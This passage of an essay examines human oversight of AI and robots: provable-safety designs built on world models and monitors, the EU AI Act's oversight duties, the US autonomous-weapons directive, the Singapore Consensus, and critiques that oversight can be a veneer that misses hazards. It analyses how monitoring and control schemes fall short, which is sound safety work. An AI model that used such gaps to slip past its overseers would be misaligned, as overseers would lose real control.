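Mobileye's driving rules already have this structure. The assumptions about braking and response times are the world model, the rule against hitting the car in front is the specification, and the proof by induction serves as the verifier. In the more ambitious version, AI systems would help write all three parts. People would not have to understand the AI system, or even the proof, because a short program they can inspect would check the proof.

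Dalrymple and colleagues give a household robot as one application. Its specification would include bringing things to people and making sure that no harm comes to them. This specification faces the problem that Sinha and colleagues raised with their example of peanuts and allergies.

The main objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough, and people are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier would then have to prove the system safe in every case. Mobileye took the same approach when it allowed for any braking by the front car up to a set maximum. Both approaches can make the system overly cautious. If a visitor in the corridor might do anything, a robot may be provably safe only when it stands still.

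Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection. One is that the proof can account for the model's own uncertainty. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an *ε* of 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 decisions a day, the guarantee is 90% for one day and about 50% for a week. These are lower limits, since most errors in the model would do no harm, but a 50% guarantee is not much use to a hospital. The calculation also needs a trustworthy value for *ε*, which is hard to get for situations nobody has imagined.

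They also point out that the most worrying scenarios involve AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. They argue that if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This seems right about prediction, but people cannot necessarily read and check a model inside a neural network. The argument also does not help with machines that are dangerous because they understand too little, as the Cruise robotaxi did.

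Their best reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and those in a world model are at least written down. A written assumption can then serve as a trigger. In their self-driving example, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold on the road and start a backup action if one is about to fail. A person on call could then decide what the car should do where the proof no longer applies. The monitors would not check assumptions that nobody wrote down, so the proposal strengthens premise 1 for known hazards but does not close the gap in premise 2.

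Manheim and Homewood call this line of work "Safeguarded AI" and treat it as a possible future replacement for limits that engineers devise case by case. Safeguarded AI is also the name of a British research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared. Better theorem provers would make verification easier but would not show that the world model is true.

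### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

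The article doesn't require the machine to recognise a limit or ask for help. A robot that never called anyone could comply, provided that staff could understand, watch and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, the article does require approval of each action, since generally no one may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it.

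According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to such rules, which assume that the human overseer is competent.

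US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, in its 2023 version, comes closest to requiring the design. An autonomous weapon must complete its engagement within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operators. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The weapon must therefore stop at a set limit, but it can end the engagement without asking anyone. The directive also requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase open to wide interpretation. The rule about time and area doesn't address Danzig's complaint that the operator sees only what the machine supplies.

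The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a non-binding statement of research priorities and practices by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its principle on human oversight of software agents acknowledges that people cannot approve every step of a long task. It recommends human decisions at defined points, which depend on an action's risk and whether anyone can reverse it, and says developers should build mechanisms that make agents pause and request human input. UN Regulation 157 also uses a boundary and a pause, in a different form, when a car signals its driver to take over.

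The framework for agents from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority is more specific about triggers, listing high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Under the Consensus, developers could also relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That is sensible for common errors, but, as with the automated laboratories, a few hundred good results are weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

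### A practical compromise or false reassurance

Manheim originally argued that dynamic envelopes offered a "reasonable middle ground" between restricting AI to tasks where engineers can prove it safe, which would rule out most of its uses, and deploying it freely, which would mean assuming that nothing will go wrong. For safety-critical decisions, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly supports first limiting where, when and how anyone may use AI, and banning some uses altogether, before adding a person who can oversee the rest effectively.

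Manheim and Homewood worry more about what people will claim such arrangements achieve. They write that someone whose job is to approve a predetermined decision adds only "a veneer of human oversight" to an automated process. Some systems may be impossible to supervise at all. They argue that nobody can usefully oversee an AI system's changes to complicated software in real time, because even the software's developers often do not understand what a change will do.

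Machines that stop and ask for help could give an especially convincing false appearance of oversight. A company could show a regulator thousands of help requests, all answered within a minute, but the log would omit every hazard that didn't trigger a request. The person on call might also take the blame for an accident that nobody in that position could have prevented. In *No, we're not getting meaningful oversight of AI*, a post about the paper, Manheim hopes that better standards will make it harder for companies to claim oversight where none takes place or where it may be impossible.

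The two sides largely agree about narrow machines. Manheim and Homewood are hopeful about limited, well-understood systems, such as a delivery robot on stored corridors. The two sides disagree about general systems, where the design's effect depends largely on what would happen without it. Suppose that unsupervised household robots would cause ten serious accidents a year in a town, and that stopping to ask for help would cut this to four. If people would have bought the robots anyway, the design prevents six accidents. If people buy them only because a person is on call, the design leads to four accidents that would not otherwise have happened. The robots' benefits might still justify those four accidents, but having a person on call does not show that they do.

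Where no better measure exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest estimating how much harm supervision prevents by multiplying its rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If supervision covers 90% of the ways a machine could do harm, detects 60% of those when they occur, and leads to a remedy in 80% of the cases it detects, it deals with 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 43%, of the harm. More than half still gets through, even though each rate is at least 60%. A regulator could ask makers for all three rates, and how they measured them, before accepting that a person on call makes a machine safe.
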